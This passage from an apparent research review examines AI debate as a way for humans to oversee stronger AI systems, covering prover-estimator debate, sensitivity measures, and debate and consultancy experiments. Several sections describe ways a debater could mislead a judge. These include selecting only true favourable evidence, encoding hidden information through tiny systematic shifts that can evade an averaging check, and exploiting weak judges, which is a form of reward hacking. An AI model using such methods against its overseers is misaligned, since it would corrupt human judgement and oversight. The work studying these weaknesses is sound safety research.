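One solution is to make Alice write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, as doubly-efficient debate requires. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning was short.

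Prover-estimator debate changes Bob's task instead. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each part and no longer has to say which one is false. Alice then picks the part where she thinks his probability is furthest off and says whether it is too high or too low. They continue with that part, and a human judges the last one. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's errors, as long as she gets the direction right.

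Bob responds to the ten ranges by saying that exactly one contains the factor and that all ten are equally likely, so he gives each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true while being certain that her conclusion is false. Alice can't do much about this because she doesn't know where the factor is either. Whichever range she picks is probably empty, in which case Bob's 90% is off by only 10 percentage points and she earns little. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point.

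A dishonest Bob could use this strategy against ten claims that are all true. He would say that one of them must be false, give each a 90% chance, and be off by only 10 points on any claim that Alice picked. To make sure that an honest Alice can win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require her argument to be stable. Suppose each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, however those errors are arranged,

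probability that the main answer changes ≤ ρ × ε

If the main answer depends on ten claims all being true, a 10% chance of error in each is enough to make it certainly wrong, so ρ is 10. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition above.

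The requirement makes the method less useful but no less safe, because Alice will lose with some true but unstable arguments, while Bob can still beat false arguments on average, whether or not they are stable. The guarantee covers only the average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Bob's computation also grows at least as fast as 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts. That factor is about 33,000 for 5 parts and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99 parts, so Alice can't present 99 research papers in a single step.

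### Measuring how easily an argument breaks

Li and colleagues give a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Its guarantee holds for every question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The protocol uses fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of computation.

The measure starts from the sub-answers that Alice has given and the aggregation rule that turns them into her main answer. A sensitive block is any set of sub-answers that would change the main answer if all of them were reversed. Now give each sub-answer a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

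ρ = minimum of (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ), with the weights in every sensitive block adding up to at least 1

It turns out to be the same quantity as ρ in the definition of stability. Three cases show how it works:

- **All n claims must hold.** Reversing any one claim changes the answer, so each claim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1. The total is n.
- **66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and a majority is enough.** A majority is 50 papers, so at least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to change the answer. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 gives any such group a total of at least 1. The sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9.
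- **50 of 99 papers support it.** A mistake about any one of the 50 would change the answer, so each needs a weight of 1. The sensitivity is 50.

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the aggregation rule, a limit on ρ, and a number of rounds, d. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims, and says which of them are true. She loses immediately if the aggregation rule doesn't turn her sub-answers into her main answer.
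2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. She loses if it exceeds the limit.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. Alice has to defend her answer to that sub-claim in the same way.
4. After d rounds, a human judges the sub-claim that the debaters have reached. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

Bob can catch a wrong answer without knowing which of Alice's claims are false. If her main answer is wrong, the sub-answers she got wrong must form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the main answer. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong sub-answer. The same is true in every round, so Bob catches a wrong answer in a single debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, and repeating the debate on the order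 of ρᵈ times makes him likely to catch it.

For instance, suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support a conclusion when in fact fewer than half do. At least 17 of her 66 claims are false, so Bob picks a false one at least 26% of the time. If one round is enough to reach a claim that a person can judge, Bob has about a 96% chance of catching her at least once in eleven debates. An honest Alice who knows the right answers wins all eleven.

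Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. A liar can choose which claims to falsify so that m questions have at most an m/ρᵈ chance of finding a false one. A checker who is right at least 90% of the time therefore needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions. With one round, that is 40 questions for the 50 papers and 4 for the 66.

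This limit applies even if Bob is honest and tells the judge everything he learns. It is a limit on the total number of questions about human judgement that Bob and the judge must ask to find the flaw. If Bob already knew where the flaw was, the human would have very little to check, as in the debates between all-powerful systems.

### Chains, near-ties and wide margins

Neither Li and colleagues nor Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss cluster and sequence thinking, so applying their results to the two styles is an interpretation, though a fairly natural one. In sequence thinking, every step has to hold, so the sensitivity of a chain equals its number of steps. The sensitivity of a cluster depends on its margin. The table gives examples with 99 considerations of equal weight, and shows how the work required grows if each consideration needs the same kind of argument to support it, for three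 rounds in all.

| Alice's argument | Mistakes needed to change the answer | Sensitivity (ρ) | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 steps must hold | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |
| 50 of 99 in favour | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 of 99 in favour | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 66 of 99 in favour | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 80 of 99 in favour | 31 | 2.6 | 17 |

So when nobody can locate the error, long chains and evenly balanced clusters take a great deal of checking, while clusters with a wide margin take little. This partly reverses the claim that debate favours chains. A debater with 66 papers out of 99 can concede a third of the evidence at the start and still win after a few spot checks, whereas a debater with a 99-step chain loses in step 2 of the protocol under any reasonable limit, even if all 99 steps are true.

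The same approach fixes the problem with the bakery owner's five signs, where a judge might reject a good plan because the bank adviser's approval turned out to be worthless. Suppose the debaters agree that a false sign counts for nothing and that the answer is yes if the odds are better than even. Alice can admit that the adviser's approval is worthless, which leaves odds of 1.5 to 1, and still answer yes. Her answer now depends on the claims about the phone calls and the new cafés, because the odds fall below even if either is false. The other two signs count against the plan, so her case would only get stronger if either were false. The sensitivity is therefore 2, and Bob would check each of the two claims she depends on half the time.

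Chains of reasoning still have other advantages. A capable opponent can often find the broken step, as with the van that arrives at the cafés too late, and then the judge has to check only that step. A computer can also check some chains completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters might have to support mathematical claims with proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

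Near-ties are harder to handle. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion, Alice can't successfully defend either "yes" or "no" under a limit of 10. To defend "no", she would have to claim that at most 49 papers support the conclusion, and if she claimed 49, one mistake could reverse that answer too.

Changing the question sometimes helps. The judge could ask whether the literature is roughly balanced, with between 40 and 59 papers in support. If 50 papers are counted as supporting the conclusion, the answer changes only if at least 11 of them don't support it, or at least 10 of the other 49 do. The sensitivity is 50/11 + 49/10, or about 9.4, so Alice could now defend a truthful "yes". For many decisions, knowing that the evidence is evenly balanced may be more useful than knowing which side is one paper ahead.

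### What the debaters have to agree on first

The results depend on an aggregation rule that everyone accepts before the debate. Counting papers is one such rule, though few people would call it a good way to read a scientific literature. The bakery example worked because the debaters had already accepted the likelihood ratios. If they weighted the other bakery's failure differently, they would be disagreeing about the rule itself. They could debate the correct weight as another sub-claim, but they would still need a rule for combining the weights and a human who could say what the correct weight is.

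Bob's chance of finding a false claim doesn't depend on whether the errors share a cause, so 17 bad papers from one laboratory are as easy to catch as 17 from different ones. But if 40 sound papers all analyse the same unrepresentative survey, every sub-claim can be true while the majority is wrong about the world. To prevent this, somebody would have to notice the problem before the debate started, and the rule would have to count those papers as roughly one.

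The list of considerations also has to be complete. If Alice leaves out the other bakery's failure, the owner's odds rise from 3:1 to 6:1, even though every remaining claim is true. Bob samples only from the listed claims, so his sampling can't expose the omission. The formal model avoids this problem because its aggregation rule rejects any way of splitting the question that could give a wrong answer when all the sub-answers are right. In practice, a person would have to notice that something was missing. That may be feasible for a database of published papers, but it is much harder for everything that might affect a bakery's profits.

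Finally, Li and colleagues treat the human judge as a black box that the debaters can question but can't look inside. They think a different assumption might allow better protocols. In some results about checking computations, the checker gains a great deal by examining the code that produces the answers, but nobody has the code for human judgement.

The black box also answers every question with yes or no, and the theory treats those answers as true. This makes faint patterns look easier to debate than they are. If Alice claims that 1,000 equally weak patterns all favour her conclusion, 500 of them would have to point the other way to produce a tie, so the sensitivity is only 2. But the judge would have to know which way each pattern points. In the debate about totals, Alice made every consideration look slightly stronger than it was, and the judge couldn't see the difference in any of them.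 Random sampling finds false claims when a person can recognise them as false, and a person probably couldn't tell that a ratio given as 1.009 should be 1.

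## What experiments show about judging dispersed evidence

Experiments are needed to find out how often people and AI models recognise a false claim. A judge who spots a false claim when an opponent quotes the sentence that refutes it may still miss one when the evidence against it is scattered over twenty pages. For each experiment, it therefore matters whether one quoted passage or one step could have settled the questions judges were given.

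### Film reviews, one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested factored cognition on Roger Ebert's film reviews. A staff member read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same person supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A colleague added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

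Each judge saw either one subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely that claim was to be true. No judge saw the review itself. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

On 49 claims, this gave the right verdict 69% of the time, compared with 65% when quotations supported the main claim directly and 55% when judges saw the claim alone. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These figures overstate its accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-offs for turning judgments into verdicts after seeing the data. Two other reasonable choices gave 59% and 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

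Some true claims were rejected because of the rule for combining the steps, which let doubts about sound steps accumulate as they did in the bakery owner's plan. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a similar problem for a person who questions an AI system's argument one detail at a time. Each further check guards against false claims but gives a true one another chance to fail. Ought's rule also treated every argument as a chain, so a claim failed when judges doubted one of its four subclaims, even if the other three were enough to support it.

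Ought then examined 21 wrong verdicts. In six of the twelve cases where a true claim failed, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect to fit in a short argument. One film review describes the indignities a woman called Ruth suffers: an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck belching smoke in a traffic jam, a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable, which a judge who sees only a couple of hundred characters of it can't tell.

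Scattered evidence also led judges to accept false claims. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and it was supported with quotations from a review that called the characters "kids" and "brats". Other remarks in the review suggest that they are older (one is a college graduate), but the opponent could reply only with a short quotation, and no short quotation contained all the hints. In eight of the nine cases where judges accepted a false claim, they had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

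The experiment was small, and the people who wrote the claims knew its purpose. It is still unusually informative, because Ought traced particular errors to evidence that wouldn't fit into one quotation. Some of the trouble came from the rules, which didn't let an opponent summarize evidence the way a debater can. Writing "several remarks show that these people are adults" could have helped the judge, although the judge would then have had to trust the summary or ask for the remarks.

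### Debates about a hidden text

Meanwhile, researchers were testing debate on QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues published two papers on these tests whose titles give the results: *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*.

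Later teams hid the text from the judge and let the debaters quote it. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for an answer that may be wrong. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) both found that judges did better with debate. Khan's human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit was weak or absent for mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full.

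Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this pattern to suggest that some of the early gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking it better. When a debater quotes the right paragraph, the judge has little left to do. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the judges' errors in Michael's human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can correct this with one quotation if the evidence is in one place, but may run out of room if it takes twenty passages to show what a story implies.

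Overall accuracy can't show how judges did on questions whose evidence is spread across a text. QuALITY's texts are long enough for that, but a single sentence in a long text can also be enough to answer a question. To find out, someone would have to sort the questions by how many passages a reader needs and compare debate's benefit at each level.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges who already have strong opinions. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Both cited sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancies,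 one copy argued for an answer picked at random.

Judges gave a verdict before and after each of 896 sessions:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The 10-point difference in final accuracy comes mostly from people with mainstream views, whom a lone adviser often talked out of correct answers. They went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance.

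Consultancy is a fairly weak comparison for debate here, because the adviser was wrong about half the time. The published subgroup results imply that judges ended up right in 84% of sessions where the adviser argued for the truth and 37% where it argued for a falsehood. If judges had behaved the same way with a more reliable adviser, consultancy would have matched debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. The size of debate's advantage therefore depends heavily on how reliable the adviser is. Debate can still be useful, because a supervisor may not know how often an adviser is right.

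It is hard to say how dispersed the evidence was. Fact-checkers had labelled the claims by comparing them with journal articles, and one good trial might settle a claim about masks, while another claim might need several studies. The main results are broken down by the judges' beliefs and confidence, not by how many studies a claim needed. AI graders found that debaters relied most on presenting conflicting evidence, which the graders detected in 67% of cases, so judges probably had to do some weighing. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether they weighed many items or looked for one study that seemed decisive.

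GPT-4o scored 69.8% when it judged the debates itself, about as well as people did. It scored 78.5% when given a human participant's demographic details and beliefs to imitate.

### Several judges after one debate

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published less favorable results for AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair in three short turns. Each of the 507 human participants took part in only one session, and about half started with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

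People who read a debate about their own question went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. People who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started unusually low, though. Debate corrected more people than it misled, but only 53 of the 92 people who read one were right at the end, which is not clearly better than tossing a coin.

Some participants answered a different question on the same topic after the debate. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% beforehand. The increase suggests that the correction may have spread to related beliefs, but it is too small to establish this.

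Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a separate condition, small groups discussed the debate before giving a final answer. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

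Debate had mixed effects on AI judges with no assigned beliefs. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that decline could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate mainly helps when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the stronger models probably knew most of the facts already.

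For the AI panels, the researchers instructed each judge to hold a true or a false general belief. When three identical judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In discussions that didn't require agreement, a copy alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy alone in holding the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven identical judges did no better than panels of three.

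Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, which improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Still, we would expect this result if varied judges share fewer mistakes than identical ones.

A panel can average out its members' separate errors, but it can't weigh evidence that the debaters left out. With three turns of 100 words each, a debater had room for only a few considerations. Carro and colleagues call their task "structurally simple" because its difficulty lay in unfamiliar facts rather than long reasoning. Many of the questions look as if a single verified fact would settle them. But the judges had no source to check facts against, so they practised deciding which of two confident speakers to believe.

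### Where one counterexample is enough

The clearest benefits come from tasks at the other extreme. Elasky and colleagues had one AI model solve 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, and a weaker model judge whether each solution was correct. In consultancy, the solver also argued for its solution. In debate, a critic assessed whether the solution was correct and gave its reasons. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong, so this consultancy is a fairer baseline than one where the adviser argues for a random answer.

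The score they used, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so approving everything earns a poor score. Debate raised it in three of five pairings of models:

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
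| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts it gave after a consultancy, but in only 31% of those it gave after a debate. Once a critic had spoken, the judge mostly summarised the dispute. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

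Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and in the successful pairings the judge gave the same verdict with or without them in at least 94% of cases.

A wrong program fails on some input, and a wrong puzzle solution has at least one wrong square. A critic can settle the matter by finding that input or square, and the judge can confirm it. The experiment therefore tests debate about chains of reasoning well but hardly tests the weighing of many considerations. Rebuttals may have added so little because a single confirmed error was decisive. The other side's reply should matter more when a critic argues that a plan's merits don't outweigh its drawbacks.

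Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will also help with open-ended work, where the evidence is often scattered, but they say they haven't tested this. Their examples are a hidden causal assumption in a research proposal and a hidden confounding factor in an experiment, and each of these is still a single flaw that a critic could point to. The gpt-oss judge stopped checking code it could have traced by hand, and a judge like that is unlikely to do better in harder cases, where there is no program to trace.

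Researchers have also begun to train models with debate instead of only testing them, and Carro and colleagues summarise the results so far. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. When Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker AI judge to train a model in mathematical reasoning, the model's accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) reported the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

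### Choosing between research proposals

A single quotation can rarely settle which of two research projects is more worth doing. A proposal can be important but impractical, or practical but unoriginal, and the reader has to weigh these qualities together. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models make such choices the way experienced AI safety researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to questions about AI safety. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores.

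The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher whose preference set the answer. Those scores agreed with the answer 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met that condition.

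Models released after Fable 5 did no better. Baig and colleagues note that two of them, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance despite being among the best on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so rankings of the models are unreliable. The repeated failure of strong models to beat guessing is harder to attribute to chance.

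Experts agree about research proposals less often than the 77% suggests. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues credit discussion together with confidence filtering for the rise to 68%, but agreement rose after discussion only among strongly confident researchers, from 59% to 68%. Among all preferences, agreement between people in different discussion pairs was 49% after discussion. Requiring a two-point gap removed most of the close calls, so TASTE tests judgment where the gap is wide, and there may be no expert answer to match on near-ties.

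In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A debater could correct such mistakes by quoting the proposal or the earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, the researchers valued importance, practicality and novelty differently, or disagreed about how to combine them. Here, as with the bakery's signs, a debater may have no false statement to expose.

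The models' mistakes look more like giving one consideration far too much weight. The instructions told them not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but this drove 42% of their choices when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these 18 same-question pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it judged only about a quarter of the 18 correctly. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

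Commenters on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had much chance to think. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while the models used few tokens and had nobody to discuss the proposals with. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but the other models didn't improve consistently with more thinking. Nobody in this experiment debated the proposals in front of a judge, so it measures the weakness that debate would have to make up for, but doesn't test whether debate can.

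### Scoring guides and overall impressions

Formulas predict students' grades and job performance better than people's overall impressions do, which suggests giving AI graders a list of criteria instead of asking for an overall impression. TASTE offers a partial test, in which Baig and colleagues compared the same models' results with and without the scoring guide that the researchers had used.

| Model | Without the guide | With the guide |
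|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% |

All five improved, although three of the gains are small enough to be noise. Adding examples of the researchers' own preferences had inconsistent effects, raising GPT-5.6 Sol to 54% but lowering Opus 5 to 41%. Models that saw examples often relied on crude shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

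The guide told the models what to look for, but they still made one overall choice. A proper comparison would have a model score each criterion separately, add up the scores by a fixed rule, and see whether the total predicts experts' preferences better than the model's overall verdict does. The human half of this comparison could use existing scores. The researchers graded each proposal's goals and approach separately and also gave an overall score, but Baig and colleagues used only the overall scores to build the test. Anyone with access to the data could check whether the sum of the two separate grades agrees better with other researchers' judgments than the overall score does.

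### The same judges on both kinds of question

The largest measured gains from debate are on questions that one counterexample can settle, while models do worst when nothing settles the question. These results don't establish that debate suits chains of reasoning and fails on clusters of weak considerations, because the programming and research experiments also used different models, judges and measures of success, and only one of them included a debate. Testing that conclusion would require giving the same judges and debaters matched questions of both types.

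Researchers could test this with invented case files. Each file might describe a bakery considering expansion. In the chain version, the plan needs four conditions to hold, and in half the files one document shows that a condition fails. In the cluster version, twenty signs conflict and none is decisive. The researchers would choose the signs' likelihood ratios in advance and tell them to the debaters and judges, so the file would determine whether the expansion is more likely than not to pay off. The two versions would need to be equally long, and equally hard for someone who reads the whole file without hurrying. Otherwise a poor result on clusters might only show that those questions were harder.

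Judges would then work either alone or with a debate, without enough time to read everything. The main question is how much more debate improves accuracy on chains than on clusters. Varying the margin in the cluster files would test the theoretical prediction that lopsided clusters need little checking and near-ties need a lot. Some files could also include several signs from one source, to test whether an opponent points this out and whether the judge then discounts them.

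Such an experiment would need roughly 2,600 judgments, about 660 in each of the four conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two gains. This assumes that judges are right about 70% of the time and that each judgment is independent. Rahman and colleagues collected 896. An easier first step would be to have readers mark how many separate passages each question needs in debates that researchers have already run, then recalculate accuracy separately for questions that need one passage and questions that need ten.

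## Whether an overseer should prefer arguments that can be checked

Until someone runs such an experiment, people who supervise AI systems have to decide which kinds of argument to accept from them. One policy is to ask for chains of reasoning wherever possible, because anyone who doubts a chain can pick a step and check it. Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for making decisions, but he also makes much of the case for this policy. In the GiveWell post, he writes that the world has a greater need for more sequence thinking than for more cluster thinking.

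Karnofsky's main reason is that other people can examine a chain of reasoning. Many of his own outside views are rules of thumb, such as that plans of a certain type turn out badly. They come partly from personal experiences that he finds hard to analyse and even harder to share, so other people can't easily criticise them. A cost estimate, by contrast, has its assumptions written down. Karnofsky thinks his organisation's estimates have probably done more good by making the staff clarify and debate their views than by showing that some top charities were better than others. People who strongly favour sequence thinking have often pushed him to explain his views more fully, and he has rarely regretted doing so.

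Karnofsky also thinks chains of reasoning help people learn. In his experience, sequence thinkers ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but eventually understand it more deeply, while cluster thinkers tend to start with reasonable beliefs and improve less with study. Someone who understands the causes may still be able to predict what will happen in a radically unfamiliar case, where rules of thumb based on familiar cases are little help. He offers no data for this. If he is right, it matters for oversight, because supervisors will often want an AI system's help with questions that have no close precedent.

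But a transparent argument can still be a bad one. Karnofsky warns that transparency "should not be confused with rationality of thought", and he doubts that chains protect people from bias as well as many believe. The most important numbers are often guesses, so a person can often reach whatever conclusion they want. A donor who is fond of the space charity can keep raising the estimated value of space colonization until the charity wins. The chain does let a critic see the number and object to it. This only helps if somebody looks, which favours debate, because debate rewards the opponent for looking.

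### When a refuted reason is replaced

Suppose the bakery owner says the expansion will pay because the bank's adviser approves of it. A friend points out that the adviser only repeated what the owner had said. The owner replies that the new cafés were the real reason. When the friend finds that half of those cafés have closed, the owner brings up the phone calls. All three reasons may have been part of an honest cluster, or the owner may have made up their mind long ago.

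Helen Toner raised this problem in the comments on the GiveWell post. Karnofsky had suggested that intelligent cluster thinkers sometimes give one unconvincing reason for a belief because they can't list all the perspectives they are weighing. Toner liked the point but thought the behaviour looked very similar to rationalization, in which someone who loses one argument raises another, regardless of how much either influenced the original conclusion.

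Karnofsky answered that the two are often hard to tell apart and that he makes mistakes in both directions. Until he knows more, he gives the person's view intermediate weight. He wanted sequence thinkers to be slower to dismiss a person who seems credible for other reasons.

Beckstead was at least as worried about his own rationalizing. Someone with ten arguments can dismiss the loss of one, and critics rarely refute several at once. He therefore thought a good cluster thinker should re-examine the other nine whenever one is seriously weakened. Karnofsky agreed about the danger but added that people can also rationalize with a single chain of reasoning, although its transparency may make this harder if they seek out criticism.

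These remedies depend on people examining themselves honestly, which nobody can assume an AI system trained to win debates will do. A judge could instead check whether the stated odds change as they should when a reason is lost. Losing the adviser's approval should halve the owner's odds of 3 to 1. If the owner still says 3 to 1, they have either found new evidence or were never relying on the reasons they gave. A judge could make both debaters list their considerations and weights before the exchange starts, and treat later additions with suspicion. That would expose replaced reasons without the judge having to guess at motives. It would also penalise honest afterthoughts, and it wouldn't stop a debater from starting with a misleading list.

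### True statements from someone who wants to win

If 100 independent signs bear on a question, and fifty favour "yes" with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each while fifty favour "no" just as strongly, the evidence is evenly balanced. An adviser who wants a "yes" can describe only the fifty favourable signs without saying anything false. A judge who multiplies their ratios gets odds of about 117 to 1 in favour of "yes".

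The judge has treated the signs as if they had turned up by chance. But a capable adviser could find fifty favourable signs for almost any claim, so finding fifty for this one is very weak evidence that it is true. A more capable adviser can find more signs, and the judge should learn less from how many there are.

A chain leaves less room for this, because an adviser can't omit a false step if the conclusion depends on it. The adviser can still search many possible chains for one whose flaw nobody will notice, and a more capable system can search more of them. But the opponent still has the definite task of finding the bad step.

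An opponent can also supply the signs that a one-sided adviser left out, but this doesn't always show the judge where the balance lies. If 60 of the 100 signs favour "yes" and 40 favour "no", the odds are about 6.7 to 1. But if each debater has time to present only ten, the judge hears ten on each side and may conclude that the question is evenly balanced. The debaters would have to argue about the total instead, and the judge might then have to settle a dispute about one tiny weight.

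A debater can sometimes influence the judge without giving the opponent anything to object to. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater who wins with a correct answer and uses its freedom in how to argue to convey something else. In the paper's example, the debater proves that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence to hint that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms an impression about the cause, which nobody debated.

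Their mathematical model uses doubly-efficient debate, in which a debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation. Both sides estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. The debater exploits this by shifting every report slightly up if some hidden hypothesis is true and slightly down if it is false. Call the size of the shift Δ and the number of steps T. A shift below 1/(16d) barely affects the debater's chance of winning against an honest opponent. Here d is about 150 times K, the measure of how easily small changes in the probabilities alter the verdict. Yet the information that the transcript reveals about the hypothesis grows at least in proportion to

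Δ² × T

until little is left to reveal.

Even with K at 1, the shift has to stay below about 0.04 percentage points, so the debate would need millions of steps to reveal much. No person would read such a transcript, though another AI system might. The theorem also measures only how much the transcript reveals, and doesn't show that anyone reaches a wrong verdict or forms a false belief. It does establish that a judge can hold every statement to a strict standard of accuracy without controlling what the statements convey together. A debater who argues in ordinary language and picks which true facts to mention has far more freedom than the debater in the theorem. Holland and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2026) on how language models can manipulate beliefs without directly false claims.

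A partial repair lets the opponent challenge the average error over a run of reports as well as a single report. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, while a constant shift remains. With a run of W reports, the check catches shifts of 1/(d√W) or more, so catching the largest shifts that used to be safe takes a run of about 256. A debater who shifts the reports by that much then wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

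This requires the judge to estimate the right answer for every report in the run instead of for one disputed report. The check also detects only one pattern, so a debater who shifted some reports up and others down, following a code that a reader knew, could keep the average near zero and pass.

### Links and strands in court

Courts have long asked lay jurors to judge adversarial argument, and have had to work out how jurors should treat evidence that is weak by itself. In *Regina v Exall And Others* (1866), the English judge Pollock told the jury that circumstantial evidence is like a rope made of several cords. One cord might not hold the weight, but three together may be strong enough. He said it was wrong to compare such evidence to a chain, because a chain falls if any one link breaks.

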